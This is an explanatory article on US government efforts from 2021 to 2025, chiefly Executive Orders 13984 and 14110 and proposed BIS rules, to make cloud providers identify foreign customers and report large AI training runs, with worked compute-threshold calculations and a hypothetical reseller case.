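# United States attempts to make cloud providers oversee AI training, 2023 to 2025

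## Rented computing power and the government's powers over it before 2023

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government tried several times to make these companies oversee the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. It wanted them to identify their foreign customers, report large training runs and, in some cases, refuse service. In a training run, a model learns from data, and the largest runs use thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips because building a data center full of them is expensive. The provider therefore knows something about who is using its hardware and can cut a customer off.

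On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump ordered identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud providers because hackers were renting American servers. This first measure had nothing to do with AI. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train certain large models. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a single rule to carry out both orders, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A year later BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that also set conditions on companies running data centers abroad. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not formally rescind the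 rule until November 15, 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It combined the rescission with a new rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data center by a customer who never receives the chips.

### What a provider can see

The kind of cloud computing at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its choice of software on them. A finished chatbot also runs on remote computers, but it is not IaaS, because its users do not choose the software.

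To train a model on rented computers, a developer opens an account and reserves a cluster, which is a group of computers linked closely enough to work on one job. Each computer holds several AI chips. The developer controls the machines over the internet, installs its own training software, copies in its data and starts the run. At the end, the developer has the model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The provider supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network, replaces parts that fail, and bills the developer.

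*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. It found that a provider has, by default, its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The provider knows who pays, what the contract covers, which machines the customer has reserved and for how many hours. It does not know what data the customer is using or what the code does, so it has no direct knowledge of what the computing is for. To check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would have to look inside the customer's files.

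Even the billing data, though, puts a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the rating of an Nvidia H100 on 16-bit numbers. Thirty days hold about 2.6 million seconds. The customer cannot have used more than

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

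The true figure will be lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The customer may also have trained several small models instead of one large one, or used the chips for something other than training, such as weather simulation. Heim and colleagues think that providers could narrow down these possibilities, and could likely tell large-scale training from large-scale inference (running a finished model for its users) without reading any code. They are more cautious about customers who try to disguise their work, which they consider an unsolved problem.

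Even the best measurements leave some activity out of view. A developer can split its work among several providers so that none sees the whole. A reseller can rent machines and let them out again, so that the provider's records show the reseller rather than the end user. Some of the leading AI companies own their data centers or work in exclusive partnership with a company that does. A duty to check customers does little about a company that uses its own data centers, unless the rule also covers internal use, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

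### Identify, report, refuse

A government can require a cloud provider to identify its customers, report their AI training to the authorities, or refuse them service. Airlines routinely identify customers and refuse service when they check passengers' documents and deny some of them boarding.

To meet a duty to identify customers, a provider checks documents, and it can finish most of this before the customer uses a machine. A reporting duty is harder to meet, because the provider must know, or reasonably guess, what is happening on machines whose contents it does not normally inspect. Reporting also goes further than keeping records, because the provider must report without waiting for the police to bring a warrant.

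Refusing service is technically the easiest, since every provider can already close an account. The hard part is deciding whom to refuse. If the government names the customer, the provider only has to follow a list, but if it describes a forbidden kind of customer or use, the provider has to judge who fits the description and takes the blame for mistakes.

### The model from banking

Rules that make private companies check their customers for the government come mainly from banking, where the practice is called "know your customer". The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require records and reports from financial institutions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added a specific duty to identify customers. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act directed the Treasury to set minimum standards for verifying the identity of anyone who opens an account, keeping records of the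 check, and comparing names with government lists of suspected terrorists.

Cloud computing looks easier to oversee than banking in one respect. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host the training of a frontier model than can hold a deposit. But banks' duty to monitor their customers rests on statutes that Congress wrote for the purpose, and no such statute existed for cloud providers. The government therefore had to rely on laws made for other purposes. It had two to choose from, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the law of export controls.

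### The emergency powers route

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), enacted in 1977, lets a president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. It covers services as well as goods, so the government does not have to show that a cloud provider has shipped anything. The authority depends on the emergency, which lapses under the National Emergencies Act unless the president renews it each year. It does not cover American customers, even those that train models on the same machines as foreign customers.

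President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and Trump built on it in the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021). He found that foreign hackers were renting US servers, attacking from them, destroying the evidence and moving to other servers before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers of American server capacity made the hackers even harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser, presented the order as closing a longstanding security loophole.

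Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations of two kinds. The first would make US providers verify the identity of every foreign person who obtains an account, and keep records of:

- the person's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the person used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

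The Secretary could exempt a provider, for instance one that followed good security practice against abuse.

The second set of regulations would let the Secretary impose "special measures" that prohibited accounts or attached conditions to them. The Secretary could act against a country after finding that a significant number of people there were offering US cloud services that hackers used, or were obtaining such services for hacking themselves. The Secretary could also act against a single foreign person found to have a pattern of doing either. Before acting, the Secretary had to weigh the competitive damage to US providers and the harm to legitimate business. No special measure could bind a provider until at least 180 days after Commerce had issued the final version of the first set of regulations, on identity checks.

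The order therefore provided for identifying customers and, indirectly, for refusing them. It contained no duty to report a customer's activities, and it mentioned sharing information with the government only when discussing ways to encourage voluntary sharing. It did not mention AI, but its definition of IaaS was broad enough to matter later. The definition covered both "virtualized" services, in which several customers share one physical machine, and "dedicated" ones, in which one customer has the whole machine. It therefore includes a developer who reserves entire machines for a training run as well as a hacker who rents a small virtual server.

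The 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposal. On September 24, the U.S. Department of Commerce instead published an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks the public questions before it drafts a rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) asked whether providers knew the true users behind resellers, how European privacy law would affect the records, and whether Commerce should audit compliance. It also asked about a voluntary or compulsory system for reporting suspicious account activity, an early sign of interest in the duty that the order had left out. Commenters had a month to reply.

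Commerce received 21 comments. According to a later Bureau of Industry and Security summary, commenters generally favored identity checks in principle, and many supported record-keeping duties across a wide range of products, but most expected the costs to be substantial. The summary also described how providers opened accounts at the time. They collected no uniform set of information, though they normally asked for an email address and a method of payment, so their records could contain little about a customer's identity.

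The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the strongest logical objection (ITIF 2021). A provider that checks only foreign customers must first know which customers are foreign. If it takes their word for it, a foreign hacker will claim to be American. An effective check therefore requires Americans to prove that they are American, which extends the rule to every customer. Commerce had raised the same possibility in its questions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* accepted the point but still supported basic identity checks. It argued that providers do not bear the full social cost of the anonymous accounts they sell, so the market alone would produce too little checking.

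A second objection was that the people the government most wanted to catch would evade the rule. ITIF expected them to use stolen cards, shell companies and verified accounts bought on a black market. Friedman (2021) reported in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse* that Microsoft and Google Cloud defended the security of their existing platforms, with support from the software trade group BSA. BSA argued that attackers skilled enough to launch operations from American servers could also get around a data-collection rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) made a similar argument and asked the administration to rescind the order. It also warned that the rule would give European governments another reason to exclude US providers and would disrupt the talks then under way on transatlantic data transfers.

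The 2021 commenters were mostly interested parties, and their argument that criminals would evade identity checks is weaker than they claimed, since criminals also lie to banks and that isn't considered a reason for banks to stop checking. The argument is fair for small accounts, because a hacker needs only one cheap server for an afternoon and can then abandon it. A developer who wants ten thousand chips for a month has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to do with a stolen credit card. Heim and colleagues rate identity checks as likely feasible when providers concentrate on customers of that size. Because the 2021 comments concerned hackers, they apply only partly to AI training.

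Commenters argued that the term "United States person" should exclude the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. The order expressly included foreign branches, which are part of the same legal entity as the provider, but a subsidiary is a separate company. Under the commenters' reading, a US provider could have served foreign customers through a foreign subsidiary without the provider duties applying to it.

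Trump's Executive Order 13984 remained in effect after the Biden administration ended. A White House notice that continued the cyber emergency beyond April 1, 2026, still listed the order among the steps taken under that emergency, and recorded Biden's order on AI as revoked. Both orders had rested on the same statute and the same emergency, so their legal basis cannot explain why only Biden's was revoked.

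### Why renting a chip was not an export

The other route is export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is permanent law and can be used without a national emergency. BIS administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are older than the Act and require licences for certain exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The regulations cover goods, software and technology. A provider that rents a computer in Virginia to a customer in Shanghai keeps the computer, so it is not obvious that the provider has exported anything.

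In October 2008, a company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providers of computational capacity could not see what application a customer was running, and asked whether the Export Administration Regulations applied to them. BIS replied on January 13, 2009, that providing computational capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

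A provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality, and it was not the exporter if a customer exported the results of a computation. The export rules required cloud providers to do less to identify customers than Trump's order later would, and the general answer also left no basis for a duty to report or refuse.

BIS attached exceptions. If the provider sent the customer software or technical instructions that were not publicly available, that could be an export. A separate section of the EAR restricts services by US persons that help with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons, even if nothing crosses a border. It applied to cloud providers only if they had "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A provider that does not see what its customers are running will seldom have that knowledge. BIS also reminded the company that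 the Treasury's sanctions might separately require a licence for service to certain countries or persons.

BIS based another part of the opinion on the technology of 2008. Some computers had been exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS decided that the bar did not apply in a cloud where software spread the work over many machines and nobody could tell which user had accessed which machine. A customer who reserves a named set of machines for a month is in a different position, and BIS had warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The opinion's main answer still holds for a reserved cluster, because nothing is sent to the customer in that case either.

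BIS applied the same approach in later advice. A second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with a provider's foreign employees who might see customers' data while working. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was then the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found no export of software when foreign users run a program on a US server without downloading it, sending in data and getting processed data back. This applied even where the user was a foreign government and the software was of a restricted encryption type. BIS's web list of advisory opinions still included the 2009 and 2011 letters in May 2026. Months later, the remote-access rule made what WilmerHale calls a significant exception to the 2009 advice.

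By BIS's own account of its rules, renting out computing power was generally not an export, so the agency largely lacked the power to restrict cloud services through export controls. ITIF overlooked this in the 2021 debate when it told Commerce that special measures were probably unnecessary because BIS could already restrict exports of cloud services to particular countries and companies.

The gap became more important in October 2022, when BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. A commenter pointed this out to BIS, which answered in October 2023 that it was concerned about the use of IaaS to undermine the controls and was still considering how to address it through regulation. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, who quote the exchange in the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, take it as an acknowledgment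 that the chip rules did not, and perhaps could not, cover rented computing power.

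## Executive Order 14110 and foreign customers who train large models

In the same month that BIS gave this answer, President Biden used emergency powers instead. On October 30, he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order concern the foreign customers of US cloud providers and rest on IEEPA. Sections 4.2(a) and (b) concern companies that develop large models or own large clusters, and for those Biden used the Defense Production Act. By the end of 2024, developers had sent the government reports under the Defense Production Act, but no cloud provider was yet required to report a foreign customer under IEEPA.

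### Reporting a foreign customer

In subsection (c), Biden found that the national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks called for further steps, and he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations. The regulations would require a US cloud provider to report to the Secretary whenever a foreign person transacts with it to train a large model whose abilities might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

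That last phrase ties the duty to its legal basis. A president can use IEEPA only against the threat behind the declared emergency, and this emergency, declared in 2015, was about hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is surely as worrying as one that finds flaws in software, but only the second has an obvious connection to hacking. The restriction mattered less than it might seem, because the order also contained a temporary test that covered any large enough model, whatever its purpose.

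Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and the Secretary could require more. A provider can learn roughly this much from its contracts and hardware records, provided it has checked who the customer is. Biden did not ask for the training data, the intended use of the model, the results of safety tests or where the weights were kept, most of which a provider could not have supplied without reading the customer's files.

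The word "train" is difficult to apply because providers don't directly know what their customers use computing for. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could likely recognize large-scale training, but Biden did not specify how much effort providers had to make to detect it or when they had to report it. A report could be due when the customer signs the contract, when the training run starts, or when the number of operations passes a threshold. The word "transacts" suggests the first, but a customer who books a year of computing may not have decided how to use all of it. Commerce had to settle such questions in its proposed rule.

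### Customers of foreign resellers

Under subsection (c), US providers would have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers reported to them each time a foreign person used those services for a covered training run. This would apply, for example, to a company in Singapore that rents machines from a US provider and rents them to a developer in a third country. The resellers' reports would have the same minimum contents as the providers' own reports, and the providers would pass them on to Commerce.

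This indirect arrangement puts the duty where the government has some leverage. Commerce would have trouble penalizing a company in Singapore, but the US provider can cut off that company's access to its machines. This is also the only place in the two subsections where Biden asked providers to refuse service. The refusal would apply only to a reseller that failed to report. A developer using a reseller could train any model it liked as long as the reseller filed the report.

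Subsection (d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks on any foreign person with an account from a foreign reseller. The checks would cover existing accounts as well as new ones, whether or not they were used for AI. Biden took most of the list of required records from Trump's Executive Order 13984 but left out the national identification number. Resellers would also have to prevent third parties from accessing the records.

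Biden told the Commerce Department to avoid placing an undue burden on resellers. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the requirements for a particular reseller, type of account or lessee, for instance if the Secretary found that the reseller's security practices already deterred abuse.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements On AI Technologies* (2023) says the reseller checks go a step beyond Trump's order, which did not specifically address identity checks by resellers. That order told US providers to check their own account holders, so a hacker with an account at a foreign reseller would have gone unidentified.

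### A duty to propose, with no duty on providers

These provisions did not themselves require cloud providers to do anything. In both subsections, Biden told Commerce to *propose* regulations, and a proposed regulation binds nobody until the agency has considered comments and issued a final version. Commerce had the power to issue final rules, since subsection (e) let the Secretary use all the president's IEEPA powers for this purpose. But Biden set deadlines only for the proposals, January 28, 2024 (90 days) and April 27, 2024 (180 days), and none for a final rule.

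The White House did not always make clear that the requirements for cloud providers depended on Commerce finalizing rules. In the report to Congress that IEEPA requires, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden wrote that subsections (c) and (d) "impose" record-keeping and reporting requirements. Officials were more exact in a later fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project. They wrote that developers "now must share" information with the government, but that cloud providers would have to report foreign training only if Commerce finalized its proposal.

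### How large a training run had to be

Biden left it to the Secretary to decide which technical conditions give a model "potential capabilities" for malicious use, and to revise that decision as needed. Until then a temporary test applied. It had two conditions, and a training run had to meet both:

- the model requires more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on whole numbers or floating-point numbers;
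- the customer trains it on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second between them, and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls a threshold of this kind a proxy for a model's capabilities. The proxy is crude, since a badly designed large model may be less capable than a well-designed small one. But it can be applied before the model exists to be tested, because the developer has to plan the size of the run and reserve the machines in advance.

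Take the cluster first. At an H100's rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the number of chips needed is

10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup>,

or about 100,000 H100s. If such a cluster ran at its theoretical maximum without a pause, it would reach the other threshold in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower. If the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum, the time becomes

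10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 29 days.

Using 100,000 chips for 29 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The customer imagined earlier, with 10,000 chips for 30 days, would have reached only about 26% of the threshold even at full speed. The test therefore picked out a handful of possible customers, whom a provider's senior managers would probably know by name, and not the hackers Trump had in mind in 2021.

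Providers know what hardware they own, so the cluster condition let any provider without a cluster of that size be sure it had nothing to report. But the condition also left a fairly large gap. A customer with 20,000 H100s could perform the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 145 days at 40% of maximum speed, and the provider would not have to report it because the cluster was too small. The same was true of a run split between two data centers that were each too small. The order also did not specify numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would make a reportable cluster if 8-bit operations counted.

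Hardly any model exceeded the order's threshold when Biden signed it. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the minimum threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models that the research group Epoch AI had published that April. The reporting duty was meant for the next generation of models, so the government would lose little information if Commerce took a few months to write the rule, but if it took several years, foreign customers could pass the threshold without anyone having to report them.

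### The separate duty on developers and cluster owners

In subsection (a) Biden told the Secretary to "require" information within 90 days, where in (c) he had told the Secretary to propose regulations. The duty fell on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and useful in many contexts, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The companies had to tell the government about:

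- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

This is far more than Biden wanted from cloud providers, for the good reason that a developer knows these things about its own model.

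The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider with a big enough cluster had to make this report under the Defense Production Act. If Commerce had finished the cloud rule, IEEPA would also have required the provider to name any foreign customer training a large model on the cluster.

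Subsection (b) also set temporary thresholds for these reports, again 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster, but here meeting either one was enough to require a report. Biden set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. A thousand H100s at 40% of maximum speed reach that figure in about three days. The lower threshold did not apply to foreign customers of cloud providers, presumably because the emergency behind the duty to report them was about cyberattacks.

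Biden needed two laws because neither covered everybody. IEEPA concerns dealings with foreign persons. The Defense Production Act concerns American industry's capacity to supply the national defense, and BIS later read the developer duty as covering "U.S. persons," meaning citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the country. A developer in another country who rented a cluster in Virginia would not normally be a U.S. person. The cluster's owner would have to report the machines, but only the duty on cloud providers would have required reporting who was using them.

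The Defense Production Act had the practical advantage that BIS could use it without writing a new regulation. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", expressly including for studies of the industrial base, and BIS was already surveying American industries under this power. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), companies had told Commerce about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The White House had an interest in presenting the order as a success and did not publish the reports, so its account doesn't show how complete or useful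 they were.

Some people thought the president was stretching the Defense Production Act. Arnold & Porter point to its recent use for ventilators, green energy and protection against cyberespionage, which critics regarded as beyond its original purpose, and cite an article by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that called its use for AI a concerning expansion. BIS replied in the Federal Register in September 2024 that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government had to know whether American companies were producing models that the defense industry could rely on and protect against sabotage. BIS added that the government had to prepare the industry for enemies who used such models. The first reason is a fairly ordinary one for an industrial survey, but the second could justify collecting information on almost any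 technology that an enemy might misuse.

Neither half of section 4.2 limited training. A developer did not need permission to start a run, and a provider could keep serving a foreign customer it had reported. Forcing the provider to refuse that customer would have required another power, such as the "special measures" in Trump's order, which depended on findings about hacking. But Arnold & Porter expected Commerce to use the reports to refine its export controls or add new ones.

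### The attempt to make developer reports regular

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the one-time survey with a permanent quarterly reporting duty. BIS announced it in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The proposal concerned the clusters that providers own and had nothing to do with foreign customers.

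BIS set out the procedure in the Federal Register. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so in the six months after the email was due. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training plans, security, weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing. Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that companies that failed to notify BIS might be forced to hand over the information, face criminal prosecution, or both.

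BIS kept the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for models and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters it proposed several changes:

- It raised the networking figure from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters with slower connections.
- It dropped the words requiring all the machines to be in a single data center, which might bring in clusters spread over neighboring buildings.
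- It measured capacity "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and chip makers often advertise the higher speed that results.
- It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does.

These changes are small, but they show how much Biden's original wording left to interpretation. A company that can choose whether to count sparsity can roughly double or halve the official computing capacity of its cluster.

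BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, a trivial burden for companies able to buy a hundred thousand AI chips. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology spread, though it said that later updates to the thresholds might limit the growth. A fixed threshold would make more and more companies report models that have become ordinary, but if the threshold rises with the industry, a model that alarmed the government in 2023 can become exempt from reporting a few years later with its abilities unchanged.

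Comments closed on October 11, 2024. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) wanted BIS to go further. He asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to send information to the government, and a registry of chips to track large clusters of hardware. A registry would have made it harder for a cluster owner to avoid reporting, since BIS could have compared the reports it received with the chips sold.

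BIS had not finalized the proposal by mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the proposal was meant to carry out. BIS had based the proposal on both the order and the Defense Production Act, and the revocation removed only the order. The January 2024 survey had shown that BIS could use the Act to question developers without issuing a regulation, but BIS no longer had a president's instruction to do so.

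## The January 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the duties Biden wanted for cloud providers in a separate proposed rule. It published the proposal on January 29, 2024, one day after the first of his two deadlines and three months before the second, and took comments until April 29. BIS used the same proposal to carry out Trump's 2021 order, so it covered customers ranging from a hacker renting one cheap server to a developer using a hundred thousand chips.

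The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the proposed rule in its regulations on the information and communications technology supply chain, which are separate from the export controls, and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Its formal list of legal authorities included two of Trump's orders, from 2019 and 2021, but not Biden's, which BIS mentioned in the statement of purpose. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), BIS compared the identity checks to those in other industries, which help companies spot fraud, theft and support for terrorism.

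Suppose the rule had taken effect as BIS drafted it. Jatobá, an AI developer in Brazil, rents computers from Straits, a reseller in Singapore, which has an account with Potomac, a cloud provider in Virginia. All three companies are invented. In March, Jatobá opens an account for a few servers. On September 2, it agrees to rent 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days, starting on October 1, to train a large model. A customer of that size would probably deal with Potomac directly, but nearly every part of the rule applies in an example involving a reseller.

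### Who counted as a US provider

Potomac is a US provider because it is a US person that offers IaaS. American resellers counted too, so if Straits were in Seattle, it would itself be a provider with all the same duties, although it could adopt Potomac's written procedures by agreement instead of drafting its own.

The proposed rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers. BIS accepted the argument that commenters had made in 2021, and wrote that such a subsidiary is not itself a US provider. So if Potomac had a German subsidiary with its own data center in Frankfurt, Jatobá could rent the same chips there and nobody would have to check or report it. A subsidiary that sold capacity on its parent's machines might still count as a foreign reseller if it held an account with the parent. The exclusion makes some sense for Trump's purpose, since he was worried about attacks launched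 from American servers, but less for overseeing AI training, because a model's capabilities don't depend on where it is trained.

BIS took a broader view of what counts as IaaS. It included free trials, and its commentary added proxy services, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their readers) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that these examples fit poorly with the definition, which requires that customers be able to run software of their own choosing. Customers of a domain name resolution service, for example, cannot run an operating system on it. The firm expected the examples to bring smaller companies under the rule, although nobody could train a large model on those companies' services.

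### Opening the account

Before Jatobá appears, Potomac must have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), which sets out how it collects and verifies customers' identities and stores the records. It must verify the identity of Straits, which is also a foreign customer, and make sure that Straits has a CIP that meets the same standards for identity checks. It must also notify BIS before it starts supplying a new foreign reseller.

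When Jatobá applies in March, Straits first has to work out whether the applicant is American. ITIF had raised this problem in 2021, and BIS more or less conceded it. Every applicant would have to give enough information to establish whether it was a US person, and providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be one. Only foreign customers would go through full verification. The draft was inconsistent about how much information Americans would have to provide. BIS's commentary asked for the minimum set of data from all prospective customers, but the regulation itself required it only from foreign ones.

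BIS kept Trump's list of contact, payment and access details but dropped the national identification number, which it considered too burdensome to collect and unnecessary for establishing identity. For a company like Jatobá, BIS added the country of incorporation, the places from which the company will use the service, and the names of its beneficial owners.

A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. Suppose one founder owns 40% of Jatobá, a second founder owns 20% and runs the company, and an investment fund owns the other 40%. The first founder qualifies through her stake. The second presumably qualifies through substantial control, but BIS did not define that term, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* points out, and asked commenters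 what it should mean. The fund is not an individual, so Straits has to look for the people behind it. An investor who owns 70% of the fund indirectly holds 28% of Jatobá, but the definition does not make clear whether an indirect stake counts.

These rules make it harder for a foreign company to pass as American. If Jatobá's founders incorporated it in Delaware, it would be a US person, but the founder who owns 40% would still be a foreign beneficial owner, so the checks would apply. They would not apply to a Delaware company with an American in charge and no foreign shareholder near 25%.

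Straits then verifies what Jatobá has told it. The provider had to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, but BIS let it choose whether to examine documents, use other means (such as looking the company up in a public register), or do both. The procedures had to be "risk-based", reflecting the services on sale, the ways of opening an account and the kinds of customers. A company that sells servers in two minutes to anyone with a payment card would therefore need different checks from one that negotiates each contract in person.

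Straits should complete the verification before it opens the account. But its CIP must also set out what a customer may do during verification, such as using the account with restricted permissions or under closer monitoring, and when Straits will refuse or close an account it cannot verify. BIS seems undecided on this, since it also asked commenters whether to allow any access before verification was complete. Straits keeps the records for two years after Jatobá closes the account or last uses it, and Jatobá must tell Straits if it adds a beneficial owner.

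### Supervising the reseller

Potomac answers to BIS for all of this. Each year, it must certify its own CIP and the CIP of every foreign reseller, attesting that it has reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and new threats. The certification form asks for a good deal of business information as well:

- the number of customers, and a description of the customer base abroad;
- a list of all foreign resellers;
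- the tools that the provider uses to detect malicious activity, and those it uses to detect the training of a covered AI model;
- the number of foreign accounts whose holders it has not verified, with the date on which it will close each one if verification fails.

BIS could require a provider to hand over a copy of its CIP within ten days, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit. After an assessment, it could recommend measures to address the risk that foreigners would train a covered model on the provider's machines. It could also examine a transaction under its existing supply-chain procedures, which let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit deals that pose an undue risk to the United States. BIS did not explain how those procedures, written for purchases of foreign technology, would apply to a foreigner renting American machines.

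If Potomac receives evidence that Straits has no working CIP, or is making no honest effort to keep hackers out, it must take steps to close Straits's account. Once it knows that Straits has not fixed the problem, it has 30 days to end the relationship. As in Biden's order, Straits has no duties to the US government. But Potomac has a commercial interest in keeping a large reseller, and because it has no inspectors in Singapore, most of what it knows about Straits will come from Straits.

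The evidence will often come from someone else, such as a victim of an attack or the police, and a training run has no victim to complain. The duty to terminate is therefore more likely to work against a reseller that hackers favor than against one that fails to notice a training run.

### Exemption for providers with their own safeguards

A provider could be exempted from most of the identity rules if it set up what BIS called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, approved by its board or a senior manager. The provider would have to identify "red flags", meaning patterns that suggest malicious activity, look for them in customers' accounts, and respond when it found one. The Secretary would consult the Defense Department, the attorney general, Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time. The Secretary would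 also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigations and joined an industry consortium for sharing data on abuse.

The exemption responded to large providers that had asked in 2021 for a risk-based approach. It suits the problem of hacking fairly well, since a provider that watches for attacks may catch a hacker whose identity documents appear valid. But the exemption did not cover the AI training reports. If Potomac were exempt, it would still have to report Jatobá's name, owners and payment details, and might first have to collect them because it would no longer have a CIP.

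### Cutting off a person or a country

The proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce use the two special measures from Trump's order to bar or restrict accounts held by a specific foreign person or by anyone in a given country.

Training a large model was not a ground for either measure. The Secretary could act against Jatobá itself only if it had been hacking or supplying hackers, not because its model looked dangerous. A measure against a country could affect Jatobá even if it had done nothing wrong. If the Secretary made the necessary finding about Singapore and barred accounts there, Potomac would have to close Straits's account, and Jatobá and all of Straits's other customers would lose their machines.

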